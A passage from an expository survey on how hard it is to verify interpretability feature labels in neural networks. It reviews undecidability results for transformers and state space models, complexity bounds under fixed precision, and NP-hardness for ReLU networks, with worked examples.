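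It remains to show that a network can check the records. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, built one for each Minsky machine. State space models are an alternative to transformers in which each layer carries a vector from token to token and updates it on the way. Theirs has three layers:

1. The first layer keeps a running total for each counter, adding 1 for every "added" token and subtracting 1 for every "subtracted" token.
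2. The second layer recovers the machine's previous state. It carries a number h, which it replaces at each token with h/4 + x, where x is the newest bit of information. This pushes older bits further down the binary expansion of h, and a small ReLU network can read off the one it needs. Further neurons check that the machine has a rule for the step, and that the counter has the right value for it.
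3. The third layer adds up the errors. The network accepts if there are none and the last token contains the final state.

If this network receives the record "added, now B", "zero, now final" for the original machine M, the running total is 1 at the second token, where it should be zero, so the network counts one error and rejects the text. The labelled feature requires only one more unit, which records whether the text begins with t.

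Alsmann and Lange showed that the problem is still undecidable without exact arithmetic, even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. That is enough for the argument because a counter is at most n after n tokens, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a text of a million tokens.

### Transformer encoders and tilings

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) gives the earlier proof for transformers. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. If accepting a text means that a feature fires on it, the problem is to decide whether the feature ever fires. Checking labels is at least as hard, because a label that fits no text is true under reading (a) if and only if the feature never fires.

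They chose a class of encoders that is as weak as possible while still having an undecidable satisfiability problem. At position i, the encoder receives the token, the number i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i. It uses hard attention, which splits its weight equally among tied positions. A small ReLU network can adjust the attention scores, and the remaining steps are ordinary ReLU networks.

The reduction starts from a tiling problem. An instance consists of a finite set of tile types, with rules for which types may be next to each other in a row and which may be directly below which. The tiles must fill a triangle with one tile in row 0, two in row 1, three in row 2 and so on. One given type must come first and another must come last. The problem is to decide whether at least one size of triangle can be filled according to the rules.

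This is undecidable because a tiling can record a computation. Each row represents the tape of a Turing machine at one moment, and the rules for vertical neighbours ensure that each row follows from the previous one. After i steps, a machine that starts at the left end of its tape can have changed only the first i cells, so the triangle has enough room. A complete tiling then records a halting run, much as the list of tokens does for the Minsky machine.

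The input text lists the tiles row by row, and the encoder checks it using four layers. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column. For the tile at position 9, an attention head attends to all positions j for which 1 + 2 + … + j is at most 8, which are positions 1, 2 and 3. It averages a number that is 1 at the first token and 0 everywhere else, and gets 1/3. The network uses this average to compute the tile's row, which is 3, and then its column, which is 2 (counting from zero).

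In the third layer, three attention heads find the previous tile, the next tile and the tile directly below. For a tile in row 3, the tile below is four positions later, so position 9 attends to position 13. ReLU networks then check the rules, and the fourth layer combines the results at the last token. The encoder accepts a text exactly when the text lists a valid tiling.

Sälzer and colleagues conclude that no fully automatic method for these encoders can be both sound and complete, although incomplete methods are still possible. All the numbers in the construction grow at most polynomially with the length of the text, so a logarithmic number of bits is again enough. (The same paper shows that the problem becomes decidable if the texts have a maximum length or if the number of bits is fixed.)

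### Softmax attention and simpler networks

The construction relied on hard attention and position numbers that grow without limit, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for softmax attention. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) showed that it does, even with only two attention layers and no information about positions.

Their proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can do this for every equation. They turn an equation into a transformer by letting the number of times each token occurs stand for the value of a variable.

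Suppose a network checks whether x² = 2y² + 1, where x is the number of a's in a text and y is the number of b's. A text with three a's, two b's and an end marker has six tokens. If all attention scores are equal, softmax attention computes an average, so averaging a number that is 1 at every "a" and 0 elsewhere gives 3/6. A ReLU neuron can keep this value at every "a" and set it to 0 at all other tokens. Averaging again gives (3 × 3/6)/6 = 9/36, which is x² divided by the square of the text's length. In the same way, the b's give y² as 4/36 and the end marker gives the constant 1 as 1/36. The network accepts the text because 9 − 2 × 4 − 1 = 0, which means that x = 3, y = 2 solves the equation. If the equation had no solution, the network would accept no text.

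Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved undecidability for a still more restricted class, programs in the small language C-RASP. These programs count how often a condition has held so far and compare sums of these counts. Earlier research had linked C-RASP to the tasks that transformers can learn from short texts and then perform on longer ones. No algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one text, even for programs with only two levels of counting.

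This makes it harder to dismiss the undecidable cases as networks that training could never produce. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also trained small transformers to recognise texts in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. Accuracy was at least 99% on texts of up to 500 tokens and at least 94% on texts of 501 to 1,000 tokens. But this task involves only a single inequality, and the networks did not learn it perfectly. An undecidable family needs exact equations with several variables, and there is no evidence that language models learn these from ordinary text.

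### One network and many networks

Like all undecidability results, these leave open what can be proved about a single label on a single network. For example, there may be a proof, specific to one model, that its Golden Gate Bridge feature fires only on mentions of the bridge.

Checking labels can be undecidable even when the network is fixed, if the label can still vary. *The Counting Power of Transformers*, by Sälzer and colleagues, also proves a theorem about networks that receive a text w followed by extra tokens from a separate alphabet. It implies that for some fixed transformer with two attention layers, no algorithm can decide, for every w, whether the transformer accepts some such continuation of w. Each w gives a different label for the same feature, namely that it never fires on such a continuation of w. A company that wanted to check an unlimited supply of labels on one model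 could therefore face an undecidable problem, at least in theory.

### Refuting and confirming by enumeration

If F and c can both be computed for every text, a simple procedure can search for a counterexample. It goes through all texts in order of length, computes F and c for each, and stops at the first one that violates the label. The procedure always finds a counterexample eventually if the label is false, but it runs forever if the label is true. Running for any length of time without finding a counterexample does not prove the label true.

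For the feature that fires on halting runs, this search amounts to waiting for M to halt. Waiting can confirm that M halts, but no amount of waiting can confirm that it never will. The truth of a label under (a), (b) or (c) resembles M never halting. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives a stronger form of Rice's theorem that reflects this asymmetry, in which every non-trivial property of the languages that programs accept is at least as hard to check as either "this program halts" or "this program never halts".

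No algorithm can calculate, from the size of a network, how long the shortest counterexample to a label could be. If one could, checking every text up to that length would settle whether the label is correct, and the problem would be decidable. Yang and colleagues state this precisely for C-RASP, showing that no computable function of the programs' size limits how long a text one may need to tell two programs apart. In practice, even a limit of a hundred tokens would leave far too many texts to check.

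Refuting a false label by enumeration also depends on both functions always halting. Suppose the model's reply can be arbitrarily long, and reading (b) means that whenever a text mentions a bridge, the feature fires at some point while the model generates its reply. If the feature hasn't fired after a million tokens, it may still fire later, so even a false label may never be refuted.

A better strategy is to search for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. One program goes through all texts looking for a counterexample, while another goes through all formal proofs in some accepted system of axioms looking for a proof that the label is true. This can confirm many labels that going through texts alone never could. But if one of the two searches always succeeded, the strategy would decide the problem, which no algorithm can do. So for any system of axioms that proves only true statements,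 there is a network whose label is true but for which both searches run forever.

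## Finite precision and bounded length

The undecidability proofs for encoders rely on texts of unlimited length and on numbers that need more bits as the texts grow. Deployed language models, however, store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, and accept texts only up to a maximum length, called the context length. This leaves finitely many possible inputs, so if a label's concept function is computable, an algorithm can decide whether the label is correct by checking every input.

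This objection is correct, and it also applies to models that generate text. Jiang and colleagues proved that softmax transformers can simulate Turing machines, but according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, their proof needs a number of bits that grows in proportion to the machine's running time. No deployed model has a number of bits that grows this way. But "decidable" only means that some algorithm eventually finishes, however long it takes.

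### How many inputs there are

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context length of 100,000 tokens. There are 50,000^100,000, or about 10^469,897, texts of maximum length, and the shorter texts add almost nothing to the total. A computer that checked 10^18 texts per second for 10^18 seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, could check every text of seven tokens but not every text of eight.

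Checking every input is a brute-force method, like testing whether a large number is prime by trying every possible divisor. Much faster algorithms exist for primality, and the question for complexity theory is whether a feature's label can also be verified faster than by brute force.

### From a label to an emptiness problem

Most of the results concern the emptiness problem, which is to decide whether a network accepts no text at all. They can be applied to a label if a second network computes the concept function c. The two networks run side by side on the same text, and an added neuron computes ReLU(F(x) − c(x)), which is positive only if the feature fires and the concept is absent. The combined network accepts a text when this neuron is positive, so it accepts exactly the counterexamples to reading (a). The label is true under this reading if and only if the combined network accepts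 nothing. For reading (b), the neuron computes ReLU(c(x) − F(x)) instead, and for reading (c) the network adds the two.

Sälzer and colleagues give a similar example in their paper on encoder satisfiability. A network should accept a text only if every key from one list is immediately followed by a value from another. Verifying this means checking whether the network accepts any text in which a key is not immediately followed by such a value.

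The combined network is only slightly larger than its two parts together, so checking a label is not much harder than the emptiness problem, provided c belongs to the same class of networks. It is at least as hard, because the emptiness problem is the special case in which the label fits no text.

### Texts with a maximum length

Sälzer and colleagues also study the bounded problem of deciding, given an encoder and a number n, whether the encoder accepts any text of at most n tokens. This is decidable for every class of encoders whose calculations a computer can carry out. Its complexity depends on how n is written in the input. A limit of 100,000 takes 100,000 symbols in unary notation, which writes n as a row of n strokes, but only 17 digits in binary.

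When n is written in unary, the problem is NP-complete. An accepted text is a certificate for a yes answer, and it has no more tokens than the length of the instance, so running the encoder on it takes polynomial time. When n is written in binary, the text can be exponentially longer than the instance, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. Both hardness proofs use tiling problems that limit the size of the triangle, so they apply to classes that include the encoders from the undecidability proof, which can check such tilings.

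The search is the same in both cases, and only the length of the instance differs. For a model with billions of weights and a context length of 100,000, the weights take up far more space than the context length written in unary, so the unary result is more informative. It means every false label has a counterexample that is easy to check once found, but no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one unless P = NP.

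### Numbers with a fixed number of bits

If the numbers have a fixed number of bits but the texts can be arbitrarily long, there are infinitely many inputs again. Exhaustive checking is possible only if there is a known limit on the length of the shortest counterexample.

Sälzer and colleagues prove such a limit for encoders in which every number has b bits and the position information repeats after p tokens. If one of these encoders accepts at least one text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, which includes b and p.

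The proof works by shortening long texts. A number with b bits has at most 2^b values, so attention can distinguish only a limited number of situations. A long enough text must therefore contain a stretch that one can cut without changing the result. Its length must be a multiple of p so that later tokens keep the same position information. If p = 4, for example, one could cut 8 tokens but not 7. Repeating this eventually gives a text within the limit. An algorithm can then guess a text of that length and run the encoder on it, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME.

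The matching hardness proof needs an encoder that rejects every text longer than some exponentially large limit. With repeating positions, this seems to require an exponentially large period p, which would make the encoder exponentially large too. If position information can be arbitrary, a small encoder can compare each position with the limit. The problem for encoders with arbitrary position information is therefore NEXPTIME-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP. It is still decidable, because a b-bit position number must eventually start over or stay at its largest value.

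### Counting with attention

In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove an even higher bound for another kind of fixed-precision transformer. Each attention head copies the vector of the single token with the highest score. In the version most relevant here, a mask hides the current token and all later ones, and attention selects the rightmost token if several tie. The network receives no position numbers.

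Such a network can check whether a text counts correctly. Consider texts made of blocks such as

0000a#0001b#0010a#0011b#…

At each separator #, attention selects the previous separator, and ReLU neurons check that the new binary number is one more than the old one. If the first block must contain 0000 and the last 1111, every accepted text has at least 16 blocks. With N binary digits, every accepted text has at least 2^N blocks, although the network's size grows only polynomially with N.

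We can reach much larger numbers by arranging the blocks in rows of 2^N. The N binary digits in each block now give its column, restarting from zero in every row. Each block also contains one digit of a longer binary number, so each row spells out a number with 2^N digits. The network accepts a text only if its rows list all these numbers in order, from 0 to 2^(2^N) − 1.

For N = 2, each row is a four-digit binary number. If the lowest digit comes first, the row 1100 stands for 3, and the next row must be 0010, which stands for 4. Adding 1 changes a digit exactly when all the digits before it are 1. Each cell can include a mark showing whether this condition holds, and the network checks the mark against the cell to the left.

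The network also has to compare each digit with the one in the same column of the previous row. Its attention score counts how many of the N column digits agree, so all earlier cells in the same column tie for the highest score. Selecting the rightmost of them gives the cell in the previous row. (Bergsträßer and colleagues use rows that record the steps of a Turing machine as it counts, but the comparison between rows works in the same way.)

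Each cell takes N + 2 symbols, so the shortest accepted text has 256 symbols for N = 2, 10,240 for N = 3 and about 6.3 million for N = 4. For N = 10 it has about 10^308 rows, far more than anyone could write down. If a feature fires only on this text, the label "never fires" is false, but no test could reveal that. With a context length of 100,000 tokens, the counterexample for N = 3 still fits but the one for N = 4 is too long, so for N = 4 the label becomes true of all the texts the model can receive.

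### Why emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete

As in the triangle tilings, the rows can record a halting run of a Turing machine, here one that uses at most 2^N cells of tape. Deciding whether such a run exists requires exponential memory in general, so the emptiness problem is EXPSPACE-hard.

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove the upper bound by translating the network into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about positions in a text, such as "an earlier token is *dentist*" or "every token since the last full stop is a number". Attention in their model copies an existing vector instead of computing an average, which keeps every number in the network to a polynomial number of bits. Each layer can therefore produce at most exponentially many different vectors. For each possible vector, they write a formula that is true at exactly the positions where the layer produces it.

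The final formula is at most exponentially long. A standard algorithm decides whether any text satisfies a formula using memory polynomial in the formula's length, so the whole procedure uses at most exponential memory. The emptiness problem is therefore EXPSPACE-complete. So is the equivalence problem, deciding whether two networks accept the same texts. It can be solved in exponential memory by translating both networks and comparing the formulas, and it is at least as hard as emptiness because testing a network for emptiness is the same as comparing it with one that accepts nothing.

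Formulas also translate into networks of this kind with only polynomial growth in size, so a researcher can write a concept function as a formula. For example, the formula could be true exactly when "bridge" occurs in the text and "dentist" does not occur before it. Checking labels written as formulas is also EXPSPACE-complete under readings (a), (b) and (c).

Converting the network into a finite automaton first doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the automaton can be enormous. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a text one symbol at a time and switches between a finite number of states. Its emptiness problem takes only polynomial time in the automaton's size. But if an automaton accepts any text at all, it accepts one no longer than its number of states, so an automaton equivalent to the counting network for N = 10 would need more than 10^308 states. The word "succinct" in the paper's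 title refers to the fact that some transformers are doubly exponentially smaller than any equivalent automaton.

The difficulty arises even in networks that cannot recognise very complicated patterns. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) shows that masked hard-attention transformers can recognise only a limited class of patterns, which excludes even "an even number of a's and nothing else".

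### Masking, ties and positions

Both models have fixed precision, but the shortest accepted text is at most exponentially long for Sälzer and colleagues' encoders with repeating positions, and can be doubly exponentially long for Bergsträßer and colleagues' networks. The counting construction depends on finding the latest earlier cell in a column. Sälzer and colleagues' encoders have no mask, and their hard attention averages over ties, so it mixes the cells from all the rows. Position numbers could distinguish the rows only if there were enough numbers, and b bits give at most 2^b. Numbering 2^(2^N) rows would therefore take at least 2^N bits, which would make the encoder exponentially large.

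Changing only the tie-breaking rule also lowers the bound. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that emptiness is EXPSPACE-hard even if every layer hides later tokens and breaks ties by selecting the rightmost token. If every layer selects the leftmost instead, the problem is in NEXPTIME. In the counting example, leftmost attention would compare every row with the first row instead of the previous one. With leftmost tie-breaking, the translation into logic needs only the operator "at some earlier position", and checking whether any text satisfies such a formula is NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete.

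Position numbers are what make Sälzer and colleagues' more general encoders NEXPTIME-hard, because they allow an encoder to reject texts that are too long. Bergsträßer and colleagues don't need them, since the counter is part of the text. (Nobody has proved that EXPSPACE is larger than NEXPTIME, but the difference in the length of the shortest texts is proven.)

### Softmax attention with rounding

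For softmax attention, the answer depends on at which step the network rounds its numbers. Suppose attention gives equal weight to 3,000 tokens, each with the value 1, so their average is 1. If the network rounds each weight down to a multiple of 1/1,024 before averaging, every weight of 1/3,000 becomes zero, and so does the average.

Yang and colleagues analyse both cases. If the network rounds only after averaging, their undecidability result for C-RASP applies, even though every number outside attention has a fixed number of bits. If the network also rounds the weights, any two networks that ever give different outputs do so on some text whose length is at most exponential in the number of bits, the number of layers and the length of the vectors. An algorithm can guess such a text and check it, so emptiness and the search for counterexamples to a label are both in NEXPTIME. Real chips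 also use a fixed number of bits for the sums inside attention, so the undecidable case is an idealisation.

The exponential length is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues show that a single-layer network with p bits can accept exactly the texts with at least 2^p copies of the letter a. That is 65,536 copies for 16 bits and more than four billion for 32. A person who understands this network can still see at once which texts it accepts, so the result doesn't show that checking a label is always difficult.

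Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, study transformers with rounded softmax attention, a mask that hides the current and later tokens, and no position information. They show that these transformers can express exactly the statements of temporal logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position".

Even this operator is harder to implement than it looks. Suppose a feature should fire if "bridge" occurred earlier in the text. One layer can detect this by averaging over all earlier occurrences, but if there are too many, their weights all round to zero. Li and Cotterell add a second layer that attends only to occurrences of "bridge" where the first layer detected an earlier one. There are never too many of these, because the first layer stops detecting them after a fixed number of occurrences. The feature fires if either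 layer detects an earlier "bridge".

These networks cannot in general select the latest occurrence, a step the counting construction needed. Since their emptiness problem is in NEXPTIME, it is not EXPSPACE-hard unless the two classes are equal. Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on a range of artificial languages. The networks reached 100% accuracy on longer texts for every language they could recognise in theory, and made errors on every other language. This supports the rounded softmax model as a description of trained networks, although the tasks were much simpler than ordinary text.

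### One fixed machine

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that undecidability also applies to finite machines. The preprint responds to a proposal by Melo et al. to build AI systems only from machines guaranteed to halt, so that exhaustive checking is possible in principle.

Its argument uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as the memory cells of a computer and the moments at which it changes them. The proof encodes halting runs, much as the reductions for encoders do. For each Turing machine, one can write a statement that is true in every finite structure if and only if the machine never halts. Gumbau Mezquita concludes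 that no algorithm can certify safety properties across all possible finite hardware configurations.

Every structure in this argument is finite, but there is no limit on their size. For one fixed structure, exhaustive search can determine whether a label is true, as Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges. Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore doesn't make any label undecidable for a single model with 16-bit numbers and a context length of 100,000. The theorem could matter for a claim that a label will stay true in all future versions, however large, but only if the possible versions are varied enough to encode the runs of arbitrary Turing machines. Gumbau Mezquita considers all configurations on the grounds that a system able to modify itself could turn into any of them.

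Hardness, like undecidability, applies to a set of instances, and one property of one fixed structure is a single instance. The preprint is therefore also wrong to claim that checking such a property can be PSPACE-hard, and that this rules out any sub-exponential method if P ≠ PSPACE. Its example is chess, which has about 10^44 positions on the usual board, but the hardness results for chess concern boards of every size and do not show how hard the ordinary game is. Even for a PSPACE-hard problem, P ≠ PSPACE would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, which leaves room for one that takes n^(log n) steps, more than polynomial and less than exponential.

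A claim about one machine also has to specify how the machine adds numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that the result of floating-point arithmetic can depend on the order of the calculations. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000 both times, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A feature close to its threshold could therefore fire on one chip and not on another, even with the same weights and text.

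Like the PSPACE claim, the NP, NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE results do not show that a particular label on a particular model is hard to check. Bergsträßer and colleagues' hardness proof relies on networks that encode very large counters, and they say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact solutions. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode these counters, since labels might be easier to check for those transformers.

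## Checking one label on inputs of fixed size

Checking a label is hard for ReLU networks as well as for transformers, because a ReLU network's neurons can switch on and off in exponentially many combinations and a counterexample may exist for only one of them. The hardness proofs for transformers need texts long enough to hold the record of a computation or a huge counter. A ReLU network has no room for either, because it accepts a fixed number of inputs.

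Suppose a network reads greyscale images in which each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a feature has the label "the last pixel is brighter than one half". This label has an exact meaning, and checking it on a single image only takes one run of the network. Even so, no polynomial-time algorithm can check it on all images for every ReLU network unless P = NP. (Each network has a fixed number of pixels, but the problem includes networks of every size.)

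### From a formula to a feature

The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, which is like the 2-SAT problem that Palumbo and colleagues' small transformer solved, except that each clause has three different variables, as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". 2-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, but 3-SAT is NP-complete.

The network gets one input xᵢ for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The literal "not xᵢ" then has the value 1 − xᵢ. If the three literals of a clause add up to s, the clause has the value

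1 − ReLU(1 − s).

The clause has the value 1 if at least one literal is true (s ≥ 1) and 0 if all three are false (s = 0). This formula comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a program for verifying ReLU networks and argued that the task is NP-complete.

The values of m clauses add up to m if all the clauses are true, and to at most m − 1 otherwise. A neuron that computes ReLU(sum of clause values − m + 1) therefore has activation 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on all others.

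This works for black and white pixels but not for grey ones. If every input is 1/2, every literal is 1/2 too, so every clause has s = 1.5 and the value 1. The neuron would fire on this input for any formula, even one that no assignment satisfies. To prevent this, the feature needs a penalty for grey inputs. The function

min(x, 1 − x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1)

is 0 at both ends and rises to 1/2 in the middle. The complete feature is

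A(x) = ReLU(sum of clause values − m + 1 − m × sum of min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ)).

A is an ordinary neuron in the second layer. The first layer computes the ReLUs inside the clauses and the penalty, and can also pass on the inputs, since a ReLU leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged. With n variables, this layer has m + 2n neurons, so the network is about as large as the formula.

We still have to prove that A fires on some input between 0 and 1 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. If the formula is satisfiable, then on a satisfying assignment the clause values add up to m and the penalty is zero, so A = m − m + 1 = 1 and A fires.

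For the other direction, suppose no assignment satisfies the formula, and take any input x. Round each xᵢ to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. This changes xᵢ by dᵢ = min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ). The value of a clause never changes by more than its literal sum, so it changes by at most the dᵢ of its three variables added together. Each variable occurs in at most m clauses, so the clause values together change by at most m × (sum of dᵢ). After rounding, at least one clause is false, and the values add up to at most m − 1. Before rounding they therefore added up to at most m − 1 + m × (sum of dᵢ). The penalty subtracts exactly m × (sum of dᵢ), which leaves

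m − 1 − m + 1 = 0,

so A does not fire. The factor m is there because one grey pixel could help to make as many as m clauses partly true.

### An example with three clauses

Take the formula with the clauses

- x₁ or x₂ or x₃
- not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃
- x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃

Here m = 3. The table gives the calculation for four inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Literal sums | Clause values | Penalty | Total before the ReLU | A(x) |
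|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.9, 1.1, 2.9 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.5 | −3.5 | 0 |

The assignment (1, 0, 0) satisfies the formula, so the feature fires on that input and on inputs close to it. Without the penalty, it would also fire on the uniformly grey input in the last row.

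An unsatisfiable formula of this kind needs at least eight clauses, because each clause excludes only one eighth of all assignments. The simplest one contains all eight possible clauses with three variables. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the total is 7 − 8 + 1 = 0. On the uniformly grey input, all eight clauses have the value 1, but the penalty is 8 × 1.5 = 12, so the total is 8 − 8 + 1 − 12 = −11.

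### From the feature to a label

To get the label about the last pixel, add one more input z and let a neuron in the next layer compute

B(x, z) = A(x) + ReLU(2z − 1).

The second term is positive exactly when z, the last pixel, is above 1/2. If the formula is unsatisfiable, A is always zero, so B fires exactly when z is above 1/2 and the label is right on every image. If the formula is satisfiable, B also fires when x is a satisfying assignment and z = 0. In the example with three clauses, the image with x = (1, 0, 0) and z = 0 gives B = 1, which refutes the label.

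The label "z is above one half" is therefore correct for B under reading (c), that the feature fires if and only if the concept is present, exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The same is true under reading (a), that the feature fires only if the concept is present. Reading (b), that the feature fires whenever the concept is present, always holds for B. For a feature that computes ReLU(ReLU(2z − 1) − A(x)), reading (b) holds if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable, because a satisfying assignment keeps this feature at zero even if the last pixel is white.

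An algorithm that quickly checks this one label for every network could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT. The concept function is extremely simple, so all the difficulty comes from the network.

### Repairs and smaller networks

Katz and colleagues also had to deal with inputs between 0 and 1, but their solution did not work. They chose a small number ε and added the expression

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

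for each input, requiring its value to be between 0 and ε. This was meant to force x to be within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that every x from 0 to 1 meets the requirement. At x = 1/2, for example, the expression is 0. The original construction therefore accepts the uniformly grey input whatever the formula says. Sälzer and Lange replaced the expression with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at 0 and 1. It equals −min(x, 1 − x), so it is the same function as the penalty above with the opposite sign. (Katz and colleagues repaired this part separately in a later journal version.)

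Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. In their construction, the output never exceeds n/2 on inputs between 0 and 1, and it reaches n/2 only at a satisfying assignment. The output is a weighted sum of first-layer neurons, which in interpretability would count as a direction in the first layer. They also showed that three values for the weights and biases are enough for NP-hardness: zero, one positive number and one negative number. It would be difficult to argue that the size or particular weights of trained networks make them safe from such constructions.

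A single first-layer neuron is easy to check, at least if the label is a linear inequality such as "z is above one half". The neuron fires when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. Whether it ever fires while the label is false can be checked with a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum under linear inequalities and can be solved in polynomial time. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) makes a similar observation about whole networks without ReLUs or other non-linear steps. These networks only compute weighted sums plus constants, so the usual verification questions about them are also linear programs.

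Allowing only black and white pixels doesn't make the problem easier. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1. They asked whether the values of some inputs are a "sufficient reason" for the output, meaning that the output stays the same however the other inputs change. A claim such as "the feature fires whenever the first three pixels are white" has this form. Checking it is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, but takes only polynomial time for a single neuron or a decision tree. (Counting the inputs that make the network answer yes is #P-complete.)

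### Why counterexamples are short

Proving that finding a counterexample is in NP requires showing that every false label has a short refutation. Katz and colleagues argued that an input that violates the claim is such a refutation, because anyone can run the network on it. Sälzer and Lange noticed a gap in this argument too. Inputs are real numbers, and if the only counterexamples had exponentially many digits, writing one down would take exponential time.

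They closed the gap by guessing which ReLUs are on instead of guessing the input. Once this is fixed, every neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the rest of the problem is a linear program. In the example with three clauses, guess that ReLU(2x₁ − 1) is on and that the ReLUs for x₂, x₃, z and the three clauses are off. The total before the last ReLU becomes

1 − 3(1 − x₁ + x₂ + x₃).

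The guess is consistent if x₁ is at least 1/2, each of x₂, x₃ and z is at most 1/2, and every literal sum is at least 1. Under these conditions, the largest possible total is 1, at (1, 0, 0). This is above zero, so the label is false. A different guess may give a linear program with no solution or a maximum of zero or less, but one successful guess is enough to show that the label is false.

If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with polynomially many digits, by a standard theorem. Every false label of this kind therefore has a counterexample whose length is polynomial in the size of the network. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is thus in NP, and it is NP-complete by the reduction from 3-SAT. Deciding whether the label is right on every input is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-complete.

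These two questions are easy to confuse. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, cites Katz and colleagues as saying that proving a property for all inputs is NP-complete, but their claim is about whether an input exists. Agarwal's conclusion that exact verification is intractable still follows, because neither question has a polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP. The two questions differ in which answer has a short proof.

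The same classification applies to much richer labels. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), Isac, Zohar and colleagues showed how to build any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" into the network. For instance, −ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−v) is at least zero exactly when u and v both are. Checking the label then means deciding whether the enlarged network's single output can reach zero. The construction also works for statements about two networks at once, so the concept function can be a second ReLU network. The specification problem remains for most labels people care about, such as Sälzer and Lange's example of an X-ray that shows a bone with a hairline fracture.

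### Why proofs of correctness can be long

If a label is true, none of the linear programs for the on/off patterns produces a counterexample. For each pattern, this has a short proof, because the inequalities can be multiplied by suitable numbers and added to give a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. But there may be exponentially many patterns. The aircraft collision avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested their program have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns.

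A proof can often cover many patterns at once. For example, the rounding argument above reduces all grey images to black and white ones. For the formula with eight clauses, this leaves only eight assignments to rule out. With n variables there are 2^n assignments, and every known method for ruling them out takes exponential time on some formulas.

If a cleverer proof system gave every true label a proof of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, but this is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because P and NP could differ even if short proofs always existed but were hard to find.

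This affects how much users have to trust a verification program. If the program reports a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by running the network once, even if the search took weeks. If it reports that a label is true, the only evidence may be a proof too long to store, and users have to trust that the program has no bugs. But many true labels have short proofs. If all the weights leading from x to the feature B were zero, for example, B would obviously depend only on z.

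### Networks with few inputs

The reduction needs one input for each variable of the formula, so it says nothing about networks with many neurons but few inputs. For these networks, most on/off patterns cannot occur. With a single input x, each first-layer neuron switches on or off at one point on the line, so 1,000 neurons divide the line into at most 1,001 intervals. With two inputs, each neuron switches along a straight line in the plane, and 1,000 lines create at most 500,501 regions. In general, N neurons in one layer and d inputs give at most

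1 + N + C(N, 2) + … + C(N, d)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N neurons. For a fixed d this is a polynomial in N. An algorithm can list the regions and solve a linear program for each one, so checking a label takes polynomial time.

The aircraft networks have only five inputs, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft. If all 300 of their ReLUs were in one layer, at most about 2 × 10^10 of the 2 × 10^90 patterns could occur. The ReLUs are actually spread over several layers, which can produce more patterns. With ten inputs and 1,000 neurons in one layer, the limit is above 10^23, and even a small image has hundreds of inputs.

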